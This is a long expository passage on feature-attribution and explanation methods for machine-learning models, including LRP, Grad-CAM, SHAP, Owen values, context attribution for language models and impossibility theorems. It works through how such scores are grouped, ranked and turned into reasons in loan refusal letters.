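In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divide the output score among the inputs, working back one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron with a share of 6 received signals of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the shares in each layer add up to the same total, all the way back to the pixels or words. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original rules give essentially the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, which is still zero when the output has levelled off. But Sundararajan and colleagues count relevance propagation among the methods that avoid this problem by using a baseline.

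DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the difference between the output and its value for a reference input. In the late-payments example, going from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, so DeepLIFT uses the average slope of 0.5 rather than the final slope of zero. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients, and takes only one backward pass. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. A lender could therefore rebuild its network without changing any decisions and still send applicants different reasons.

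*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of the same name that produces a coarse heat map. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers scan an image for patterns and record each pattern's locations in a grid called a feature map. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. The resulting heat map has 14 × 14 cells for two standard networks, and the software enlarges it to fit the image. In a picture of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog".

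To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, which was higher than for the three earlier methods they tried but still weak. They take the improvement as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than its predecessors. The weak correlation is also evidence that two reasonable ways of finding the important parts of an image often disagree. A clear map is not necessarily faithful, since some methods produce maps that hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

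### Why pixel and word scores are hard to turn into reasons

A lender can write a phrase for a column in a loan table once and reuse it, because the column has a name and means the same thing for every applicant. This does not work for pixels, since the pixel at a given position may show part of a collar in one photograph and part of a wall in the next. For the same reason, averaging its attributions over many photographs would reveal little. According to *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a method called XRAI adds up scores within segments of the image. This reduces the number of items, but someone still has to look at each segment and decide what it depicts.

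Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, but it was only 82% accurate on more balanced test images. The Grad-CAM maps were bright around people's faces and hair, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, which supported this interpretation. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps only highlighted parts of the pictures, so the researchers had to infer the role of gender, then check it against the data and by retraining. A user who sees a bright patch around a face can't make either check, and a language model that describes the map in prose would also have to guess what the patch means.

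Naming a region as the reason can also hide how attributions vary within it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Attributions were positive along the edges of the lesions and negative inside them. A doctor given only "lesion" as the reason would not learn that the network was responding to the boundary.

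A word's meaning depends on the words around it. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of "made it worth it", whose meaning doesn't come from any single word. The paper's tool lets users choose which words to group before it calculates Shapley values. In one case, a language model had advised a customer who disliked raw meat against a restaurant whose only dish was steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the right part of the text but didn't show which details mattered. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the explanation's score on a faithfulness test that deletes or inserts words rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

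In a user study, four experts found explanations that used groups chosen by people most helpful in 64% of comparisons, against 28% and 8% for two automatic methods. The study measured how helpful the explanations seemed, and people may prefer groups that match their own idea of how the model should reason. Boyle and colleagues included the deletion and insertion tests partly to counter this bias.

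### Attribution for large language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an explanation has to cover many predictions instead of one. The prompt may also contain pages of retrieved documents. Much recent work therefore uses context attribution to score parts of this material. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines it as giving each unit of the context a number for its contribution to the response.

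*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) keeps the original answer fixed and measures the average log-probability of its tokens when some sentences are removed from the prompt. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that her card has a 3% foreign transaction fee. The average is −0.2 with the full prompt and −1.4 when the second sentence is removed. The typical probability of a token has fallen from 82% to 25%, so the answer depended heavily on that sentence. If another sentence repeats the fee, removing either one alone may change very little, so the method tests different subsets. It scores sentences because scoring single tokens would greatly increase the number of possible subsets, and scoring paragraphs could hide the relevant detail. *TokenShapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values for single tokens, which could pick out the "3%" itself.

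Long answers are also harder to attribute to the prompt, because each new token depends partly on the text the model has already written. A model might copy an applicant's income from the prompt, calculate a ratio from it and then base its conclusion on the ratio. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) argues that adding up only the prompt's direct influence on each token misses such chains. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph of how the prompt and earlier output influence each new token, then traces those influences back to the prompt.

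One common test of these scores removes the highest-scoring parts of the context and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Another checks whether the scores predict the effects of removing different combinations of parts. Both test how much the answer depends on the context. If the model learned the fee during training, removing the sentence about it may hardly affect the answer, and no list of passages from the context will include the training data that supplied it. Some of the evidence is also limited. The experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used seven prompts and eight models, with one response per prompt from each model.

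Attention weights would take less computation to use as an indicator, because the model calculates them anyway, but researchers dispute what they show. Sundararajan and colleagues, writing in 2017 about an older type of network, pointed out that a word can influence the output by routes other than attention, so attention weights don't capture all of its influence. Current language models have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and after the first layer each position combines information from several tokens. A high weight on a position therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original word there was important.

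One advantage of context attribution over pixel scores is that a service can quote the highest-scoring sentence as a reason, without inventing a name for it. The user then knows where to check the answer, but not how the model interpreted the sentence or whether the model combined it with something else.

### Explanations that are not scores

Other post-hoc methods, each suited to a different question, produce explanations that are not feature scores. Several of them give a short reason directly.

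For someone who wants to know what to change, Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by looking for an altered case c that minimises

λ × (f(c) − y)² + d(x, c)

where y is the desired prediction. The first term is the penalty for missing it, and d measures how far c is from the actual case x. A larger λ makes reaching the desired prediction more important. For d, Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to produce changes in only a few features, which makes the result easy to state: "With £2,000 less card debt, you would have got the loan."

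That sentence leaves out every feature that the calculation didn't change, as well as other routes to approval. For example, a smaller loan might also have been enough. Which route is closest depends on how d compares pounds of debt with pounds of loan, and she may not be able to take the closest one.

Selvaraju and colleagues made an image version by reversing the sign of the gradient in Grad-CAM. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in a chosen class, such as a dog in the picture when the class is "cat". As with any heat map, a person has to put it into words.

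An anchor, a later proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues, instead gives an if-then rule describing what was enough for the decision. For a refused applicant, the condition might be "three or more late payments and over 80% of the card limit in use". The method searches for a short rule under which the prediction stays the same in, say, 95% of altered copies where other features vary. It also estimates the rule's coverage, the share of cases it applies to. A lender could send such a rule to the applicant almost unchanged, and unlike a list of scores, it keeps the combination of features together. But the rule doesn't show how close she was to approval or what she should do, because breaking it doesn't guarantee a different result. Other rules may also work equally well. For applicants near the cutoff, small changes in many features can reverse the decision, so a reliable rule may have to be long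 and apply to hardly anyone else. The 95% also depends on how the method generates the altered copies, just as LIME's coefficients do.

Pixels have no names, so concept-based methods have people name the concepts first. The best known is testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher collects striped images and random ones, then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets using the activity in one of the network's layers. This gives a direction in that layer that corresponds to "more striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's zebra score. The resulting reason, "stripes count towards zebra", is short and understandable, but it describes a whole class of images rather than one prediction. The method covers only the concepts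 that someone thought to test, and the TCAV score measures how often stripes help, not how much. Because the method relies on slopes, it can also miss a concept whose effect has levelled off.

Example-based explanations show similar past cases. A lender might find the ten earlier applicants who most resemble the new one and report that six of them defaulted. Another approach estimates which training cases affected the prediction most, based on how it would change if the model were trained without them. Examples are easy to grasp, and an expert can notice when a supposedly similar case isn't comparable. But the reader has to work out which shared characteristics mattered. Similarity also depends on how the method measures it, and unless the model decides by comparing cases, the ten earlier applicants may have played no part in the decision. Showing examples is also a problem for a lender because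 the most informative ones are other customers' credit files.

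## Grouping and ranking attributions to get a few reasons

A counterfactual or an anchor is already a short statement, but a lender that uses feature attribution gets a list of scores and must decide how to shorten it. The invented applicant's eight scores fall into five categories: card balances (her balance, its share of the limit and its six-month rise), account history (the age of her oldest account and the average age of all of them), income, late payments and recent credit applications. To rank the categories, the lender needs one number for each, and common ways of calculating that number put different categories first.

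### Four rules for scoring a category

| Category | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Largest member | Average per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Account history | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Income | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Late payments | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Credit applications | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The signed sum adds the scores with their plus and minus signs. Card balances come first with 0.67, and account history comes last because the +0.60 for her oldest account and the −0.55 for the average age of her accounts almost cancel. The absolute sum ignores the signs, so those two scores add up to 1.15 and account history comes first. Account history also comes first if the lender ranks each category by its largest single score. Averaging the signed scores puts income first with 0.45, since the three card features average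 only 0.22. Averaging the absolute scores puts account history first again, with about 0.58.

The four single features that count most against her are the age of her oldest account, her income, her late payments and her recent applications, none of which concerns her cards. A lender that picks the top features before grouping would therefore not mention her cards, while one that first adds up the signed scores in each group would give them as the main reason. Both would be reporting the scores correctly. Her card use as a whole raised her estimated risk more than any other category did, although no single measure of it had much effect. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, point out that strongly related features split their joint contribution, which produces many small Shapley values. Adding these values up recovers the joint contribution, which is the best argument for grouping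 before ranking.

The five signed category totals also still add up to 1.92, whereas the absolute totals add up to 3.02, which isn't the change in any prediction. But the signed sum hides this applicant's largest single score, while the absolute sum would make account history the leading reason for a refusal even though nearly half of its total counted in her favour. A lender could instead add up only the scores that count against her, which gives 0.67 for card balances and 0.60 for account history. That seems the most sensible ranking for a refusal, though it still leaves out the 0.55 in her favour.

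The size of a group can matter as much as the sign of its attributions. In *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026), researchers trained a network to recognise hair pulling and skin picking from the sensors in a wristband. They sorted the 4,800 numbers that reach the network's final stage into six groups and added up the absolute SHAP values in each. Recordings from the distance sensors came first with 12.72, recordings from the temperature sensors third with 1.68, and summary statistics of the temperatures fourth with 0.79. When they divided each total by the size of its group, the temperature statistics rose to first and the temperature recordings fell to last.

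The recordings from each type of sensor had 1,536 numbers and the temperature statistics only 64. These sizes were layer widths chosen by the developers, not counts of what the sensors measured. If a wider layer spread the same total over twice as many numbers, the average would halve, although the sensor would be just as useful. The absolute sum has the opposite weakness, because a large group can reach a high total from many tiny scores. Both measures also ignore direction, which is acceptable for finding out which sensors a network relies on, but anyone writing a refusal letter has to distinguish what counted against the applicant from what counted for her.

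### Adding scores or scoring the category as a whole

Instead of adding up the members' Shapley values, a lender can treat each category as one player in the calculation. The formula stays the same, with categories in place of features:

φ_G = Σ over sets T of other categories of [ |T|! (C − |T| − 1)! / C! ] × [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ]

C is the number of categories, and all the features in G join at once. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that this is the only division among groups that satisfies the four Shapley axioms. A group's value can differ from the sum of its members' values.

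Suppose that the applicant's card balance, its share of her limit and her late payments together raise the log-odds by 1, but that any one or two of them have no effect. If the features are revealed one at a time, the last one always gets the whole 1. Each feature comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the card category, made up of balance and share of limit, has a sum of 2/3. If the two card features enter as one player, there are only two orders, and the card category comes last in one of them. It gets 1/2, and late payments get the other 1/2.

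The Shapley value divides a joint effect equally among the players that produce it. Summing the values of a category's features therefore gives the category one share per feature, while treating the category as a single player gives it one share in total. If an effect required nine card features and one late-payment feature, the sums would be 9/10 for the card category and 1/10 for late payments, but each category would get 1/2 as a single player. So a lender that ranks categories by their sums may favour those for which its developers created the most features.

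Treating a category as one player also stops copied features from changing the scores. In the earlier example, card balance scored 18 points and late payments scored 12. When an exact copy of the late-payments feature was added, the two copies together scored only 9.3 under conditional averaging. If the two copies are treated as one player, the scores return to 18 and 12, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Grouping also helps when a developer encodes occupation as one yes-or-no column per job. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping these columns, since a separate score for each would be of little use.

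They also prove that the two totals agree when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each category, and the features in each category are statistically independent of those in every other. They add that real data rarely meet these conditions. In simulations with ten features and conditional averaging, the gap between the two totals grew as the features became more correlated, even for a linear model. When they fixed the correlation within categories at 0.87 and kept the correlation between categories low, the gap stayed small. The choice of rule thus matters less if the lender puts strongly related features in the same category.

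They also report a large gap for a curved model in which pairs of features from different categories interacted, even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because each interaction involves one feature from each of two categories, so both rules should split it in the same way. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, because the averages came from 1,000 random draws.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum of single-feature scores, partly because it takes much longer to calculate. With 50 features in five categories, treating categories as players reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. This argument is weaker for credit models made of decision trees, because TreeSHAP already scores single features quickly. Single-feature scores are also useful because they show the lender that the 0.05 for account history consists of +0.60 and −0.55.

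Grouping is even more important for measures of what a feature adds once everything else is known. Sudjianto and Burakov propose such a measure, conditional weight of evidence, which is the change in the log-odds of default from learning one part of a credit record after the rest. Suppose a record includes a card's balance, its limit and the ratio between them. Any two of these determine the third, so each would get a score of zero if scored separately. The three scores would then sum to zero, even if card use as a whole carried a lot of information about default.

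### Owen values

The Owen value gives each category the same total that it would get as one player, then divides that total among its members. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes two steps. The categories first divide the prediction among themselves by the Shapley value, and each category then divides its share among its own features by a second Shapley calculation. For feature i in a category of g features, the formula is

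ωᵢ = Σ over T, Σ over K of [ |T|! (C − |T| − 1)! / C! ] × [ |K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ]

T is a set of other categories, Q is the set of all features in those categories, and K is a set of features from i's own category. In the example, feature a makes a difference only when late payments and b are both already present. The two weights are 1/2 each, so a gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Feature b also gets 1/4, so the card category's total is 1/2.

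Equivalently, the Owen value uses only the orders in which a category's features come one after another. Of the six orders of a, b and c, this excludes a-c-b and b-c-a. In the remaining four, c comes last twice and a and b once each.

A lender could use Owen values to rank the categories and then name the main driver within each. For the invented applicant, this would make the separate scores inside account history visible again, though they might no longer be +0.60 and −0.55, because Owen values for single features can differ from the original scores. In the three-feature example, the value for late payments rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the value for each card feature falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Late payments become the leading driver only because the lender grouped the other two features.

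*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection, using synthetic data. A classifier looks for stolen accounts, and three of its features describe the circumstances of a login: an unexpected location, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, which hides a user's location. Ordinary Shapley values treat these as three unrelated pieces of evidence. A single score for the group measures how much the suspicious login contributed but not which of the three features mattered, while Owen values show both. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier that predicts disease from symptoms, switching from Shapley to Owen values changes the ranking of the symptoms.

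Naudot and colleagues also warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because a new grouping changes how the scores are calculated. If a lender redraws its categories, the average score for card balances may rise even though its customers have not changed. A high score also does not show whether the features in a category are strong individually or have an effect only in combination.

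*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) reports that current SHAP software includes Owen values, but that their usefulness depends critically on how the developer defines the groups.

### Where the categories come from

The most obvious way to form categories is by meaning. Jullum and colleagues give the example of a house-price model whose features describe the house, its luxuries, its location, its surroundings and its past sales. A lender can give such categories names that customers understand. But features with similar meanings may affect a prediction in opposite directions, as the two account ages do for the invented applicant. If the lender split account history into two categories, the age of her oldest account would count 0.60 against her. Ranked by signed sum, it would come second, behind card balances, whereas the combined category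 comes last.

Jullum and colleagues applied their method to car insurance data with 23 features, which they grouped into personal information, track record and details of the car. For one driver, a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted probability of a claim most. They write that this is unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. The score doesn't show whether her commute and her children's driving raised the prediction, because it covers all 13 features in the group, including her income, sex and marital status. Another woman in their example drives 42 miles to work, and her personal information lowered the prediction. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can disguise the contribution of a single feature, but think the benefits far outweigh this risk when there are many features.

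Grouping by correlation combines features that tend to rise and fall together. This keeps shared credit within one category, and the simulations suggest that it also makes the choice between sums and single players less important. However, the resulting groups can be hard to name. In a lender's data, late payments may be so strongly correlated with card balances that an algorithm puts them in one cluster. For the invented applicant, this cluster would have a signed sum of 1.07 and would easily rank first, but "card balances and late payments" is two reasons.

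Grouping by data source helps someone who wants to check for errors, because it shows which supplier's records mattered. If income comes from the application form and everything else from a credit bureau, the invented applicant has two categories, the credit file at 1.47 and income at 0.45. The leading reason would then be "Information in your credit file", which would be true of a great many refused applicants.

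*Shapley Sets* forms the groups automatically from the model's own structure. This should suit the mathematics, since features whose effects depend on one another can stay together, but a short phrase may not describe the resulting group. Naudot and colleagues advise grouping features only if they form a real unit in meaning or in use. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative. This is more practical for a developer than for an applicant, who receives a single letter.

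Users can also choose the groups themselves. CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets them decide which words in a text belong together. Six people with machine-learning experience and four without used it to make explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users gave it 5.0 for ease of use, and the novices gave it 3.0. The novices still gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the language model, slightly more than the experienced users' 5.8.

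The four experts preferred these explanations in 64% of comparisons. Each expert compared ten sets, so the figure rests on at most 40 judgements, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. All four experts had studied machine learning. The study therefore shows that a few specialists liked groups chosen by people, but it does not show that loan applicants would choose useful groups or want to choose them.

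### Upstart's account of its procedure

In *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the US lending company Upstart describes how it groups attributions by meaning. It says it calculates SHAP values for each refused applicant, combines them into predefined components of similar features, and ranks the components by how much they counted against the applicant. In its example, three features that count credit inquiries in different ways form a component called "Recent Inquiries". If this component is among the highest-ranked, the applicant might read that her credit report has a high number of recent inquiries.

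Upstart was also developing a system that uses language processing to cluster features with similar meanings. A large language model would draft a message for each cluster, and a person would review and refine it. The company planned to introduce this system by the end of 2024.

This description comes from the company itself, and it includes no test of whether the resulting reasons are accurate or whether applicants understand them. It also doesn't specify the aggregation rule. "Aggregate" suggests a signed sum, but the choice of rule matters a great deal for someone like the invented applicant, whose account history could get 0.05, 0.60 or 1.15. Clustering by meaning would very probably put her two account ages together, but analysing the words can't reveal that they counted in opposite directions.

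### Where to cut the list

To explain a refusal, the lender has to rank the raw scores and keep only those that count against the applicant. If it ranked single features by absolute size, the average age of her accounts would come second with 0.55, although it lowered her estimated risk.

Letters often stop at four reasons. The invented applicant's top four single drivers account for 1.80 of the 2.47 points that count against her, or 73%. The other 0.67 comes from her three card features, which go unmentioned. If the lender divides by the net total of 1.92 instead, the share is 94%, and adding a fifth driver would raise it to 107%. Dividing by the net total overstates how much the reasons cover because that total already subtracts the 0.55 points in her favour.

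Grouping attributions into categories can make the list look even more complete. By signed sum, the top four categories are card balances, income, late payments and applications, which together account for 1.87 of the 1.92 points, or 97%. The lender leaves out one category, account history, which contains the largest attribution in her record.

Giving every applicant the same number of reasons also makes very different cases look alike. Suppose another applicant has the same 2.47 points against her, spread evenly over 50 features. Her top four features would account for only 8% of those points, but her letter would look just like the first applicant's. A lender could avoid this by adding reasons until they cover a set share of the points, such as 80%. The first applicant would then get five reasons and the second 40, so no single rule keeps both letters short and complete. A simpler remedy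 is to state in each letter what share of the points the listed reasons cover.

The cut can also fall between two nearly equal scores. If the lender gave only two reasons, it would mention income (0.45) but not late payments (0.40), although a small change in the data or a different random sample could reverse their order. Naudot and colleagues recommend asking whether the leading feature would change under a different attribution rule. It would for the invented applicant, and a lender that knew this might present card balances, account history and income as roughly equal reasons.

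### Whom to compare the applicant with

All these scores compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov instead use applicants who have just passed. If f is the model's estimate of risk in log-odds and c is the cutoff, an application x fails when f(x) > c, and the comparators r satisfy c − δ < f(r) ≤ c for some small margin δ. The attributions then divide f(x) − f(r), the gap between the applicant and someone the lender accepted. The official interpretation of the US credit rules mentions both kinds of comparison.

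Suppose that the model adds up the features' effects in log-odds and that the lender approves anyone with an estimated risk of up to 20%. Unlike the average applicant, many people who only just pass also have short credit histories and modest incomes. Say that they average +0.45 for the age of their oldest account, +0.40 for income, +0.15 for recent applications and +0.05 for late payments. Subtracting these from the invented applicant's scores leaves 0.15 for account age, 0.05 for income, 0.20 for recent applications and 0.35 for late payments. Late payments now come first and income last. A young account and a low income explain why her risk is above average, but little of why she failed when these other people passed.

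For a model with interactions, subtraction no longer works, and the lender has to recalculate the scores. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* does this with a single approved reference applicant. With two features, it changes the first from the refused applicant's value to the approved applicant's, once with the second feature at its refused value and once with it at its approved value, then averages the two effects. This takes four runs of the model and no averaging over a data set. With K features and no simplifying structure, it takes 2^K runs.

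The same paper discusses several possible references. A common choice is values at or near the maximum for each feature, which compares everyone with an almost perfect applicant. The researchers consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant is the most favourable to her because, like a counterfactual, it shows the smallest changes she would need to make. But the lender only estimates the approval boundary, and a different reference for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Another option is the nearest approved point she can reach by changing only features she controls.

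The near-passing group seems the best of these for stating why she was refused when others passed. But the leading reason can still depend on how narrowly the lender defines that group, as it did for Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant.

### Features that readers understand

Even a correct ranking is of little use if the reader doesn't understand the top feature, but leaving that feature out would misrepresent the model. A developer can avoid this problem by training the model only on features that people understand.

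Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire that measures how well people understand individual features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used it to select features for two models, one predicting which customers would leave a telephone company and one predicting who smokes from medical measurements. About 30 people rated each feature. For each data set, the researchers shortlisted the eight or nine most informative features, then kept the five that people understood best. For comparison, they also trained a model on the five most informative features. In the medical data, the comparison model used two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine, in place of age and weight.

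Choosing understandable features barely changed accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions in each class, was 75.3% against 75.4% for the telephone data, and 75.5% against 75.4% for the medical data. Restricting the model to five features may have lowered accuracy more on the medical data. A random forest with all 24 medical features averaged 83.1% over 50 splits of the data, although the researchers hadn't tuned it the same way as the smaller models. For the telephone data, the full set did no better than five features.

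The evidence on whether people understood the explanations better is mixed. When 59 people rated the explanations on a scale from 10 to 50, those with understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features with an estimated probability of 64.5% for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the medical data, both clearly above chance.

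Rossberg and colleagues argue that direct comparison is the more sensitive test, and note that nobody has validated the rating scale. But people's choices show only which explanation they felt they understood, because the study didn't test their comprehension. These models use only five features, so they also avoid most of the problem of cutting attributions. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features would have to replace it to get the same benefit, and might lose accuracy, as happened with the medical data.

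### What wording removes

Turning the chosen scores into words removes more information, including direction. The invented applicant can't tell from "account history" whether her accounts are too old or too new, too many or too few. Upstart says its models sometimes treat low balances as a risk, so it uses a score to measure whether an applicant's values fit a statement such as "balances too high". It can choose another statement if that fits the data better.

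As Upstart describes it, this check compares the statement with the applicant's data, not with how the model responds to a change in that data. An applicant may have a high balance in a range where a slightly lower one would raise her estimated risk. "Balances too high" would then describe her balance accurately but mislead her about how the model would respond if she paid some of it off. Running the model again with a lower balance would show whether this is the case. Upstart also says it adjusts the wording when information is missing, so an applicant who left out her savings is told that information is lacking, not that her savings are insufficient. This is an improvement because the two reasons call for different responses from the applicant.

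A plain list of reasons usually omits the size of each attribution too, so users can't see that the oldest account contributed +0.60 and recent applications +0.35. The scores already leave out interactions, and when a lender lists "card balance" and "late payments" as separate reasons, it is even harder for users to suspect that the combination mattered.

Features that count against a prediction are easier to keep in the explanation. Rossberg and colleagues used a template that first names the features supporting the prediction, in order of attribution size, and describes each number as above or below average. It then adds a clause about any features that counted against the prediction. One explanation lists a customer's monthly contract, fibre-optic internet, lack of technical support and above-average monthly charges as reasons the customer will probably leave, and adds that below-average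 total charges counted against this prediction.

Such a clause would help the invented applicant. If she reads only that her account history was a problem, she might open another card to build a longer record. That would lower the average age of her accounts, which was the only feature in her favour.

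## What can be proved about attributions

Shapley values and integrated gradients share a property called completeness, meaning that the scores for one case add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Completeness doesn't guarantee that lowering the value of a feature with a positive score would lower the prediction.

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² each use a single feature. Both give 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 for an applicant with x = 1. Every complete method must score the feature 1 in both models, because there is no other feature to receive the credit. If x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g falls to 0.88, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a slightly higher x would raise or lower the output.

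### Inferring the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

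The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some cases outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the user has in mind near the applicant, the model's class includes models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces further out. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

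The proof uses models that depend only on the feature in question. For such a model, the feature's score is the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. One can fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, then raise or lower its output further away until the average gives any chosen score. So for every possible score, there is a model whose output rises with the feature near the applicant and another whose output falls.

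"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning in this theorem. A user looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the risk" and "raising it lowers the risk". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second is true, that the user rejects the first. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on each, and always choosing the second hypothesis achieves 0 and 1. The theorem is

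specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the scores guarantees more than guessing does. This is a statement about the worst case. It doesn't mean that half of all inferences from SHAP scores are wrong, and a user who knows more about the model may do much better.

The theorem applies to two common tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The other is finding spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the output is affected at all by something that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem rules out that inference unless one knows more about the model.

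They also ask how often, on average, a score has the wrong sign, using the simple models axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the sign of the score disagrees with the effect of a small increase in x at least a quarter of the time, provided that xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1 over the baseline. This condition is not quite enough, but the result holds if x also averages zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the stated condition, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. In this example, a baseline close to the case being explained makes the score a much better guide to the effect of small changes, which is a further argument for comparing refused applicants with people who have just passed.

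The theorem doesn't apply to local methods because they don't depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, where it exists, always gives the correct answer about sensitivity for a small enough change. In their tests with neural networks on eight data sets, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on almost every task, while gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

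The theorem is a bigger problem for the advice in a refusal letter than for its description of the decision. An attribution score can support the statement that an applicant's card balance raised the estimated risk compared with the average applicant, but not the statement that a lower balance would reduce that risk.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and a developer wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at random points would detect such an effect with a probability of 92%, and would never produce a false positive.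 If ten features can change together, the developer needs roughly 20,000 runs for a probability of over 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

A lender with four reasons to check needs an amount of computation much closer to the low end of this range. It could lower the applicant's card balance by a realistic amount, adjust the features that depend on it, and see whether the estimated risk falls. The result would hold only for the changes the lender tried, but that is enough to support a sentence of advice.

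### Features that play no part in an outcome

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even as a description. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, they consider sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if dropping any member removes the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper uses these definitions in its finding, mentioned earlier, that an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

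*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with only two yes-or-no features. The version below uses invented names and interest rates but the same arithmetic.

| Member of a partner scheme | Late payments | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% |
| No | Yes | 12% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |

The features are independent and all four combinations are equally common, so the average rate is 9%. An applicant who belongs to the scheme and has late payments is charged 10%. Her membership alone guarantees that rate, which makes her late payments irrelevant.

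The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders of revealing the features. If membership comes first, the expected rate goes from 9% to 10%, and the late payments then add nothing. If the late payments come first, the expected rate goes from 9% to 11%, and membership then brings it down to 10%. Membership gets +1 and −1, which average to 0. Late payments get 0 and +2, which average to 1. The scores add up to the one point by which her rate exceeds the average, but a letter that gave the leading reason for her rate would name the late payments and leave out the scheme. Marginal and conditional averages give the same scores here because the features are independent.

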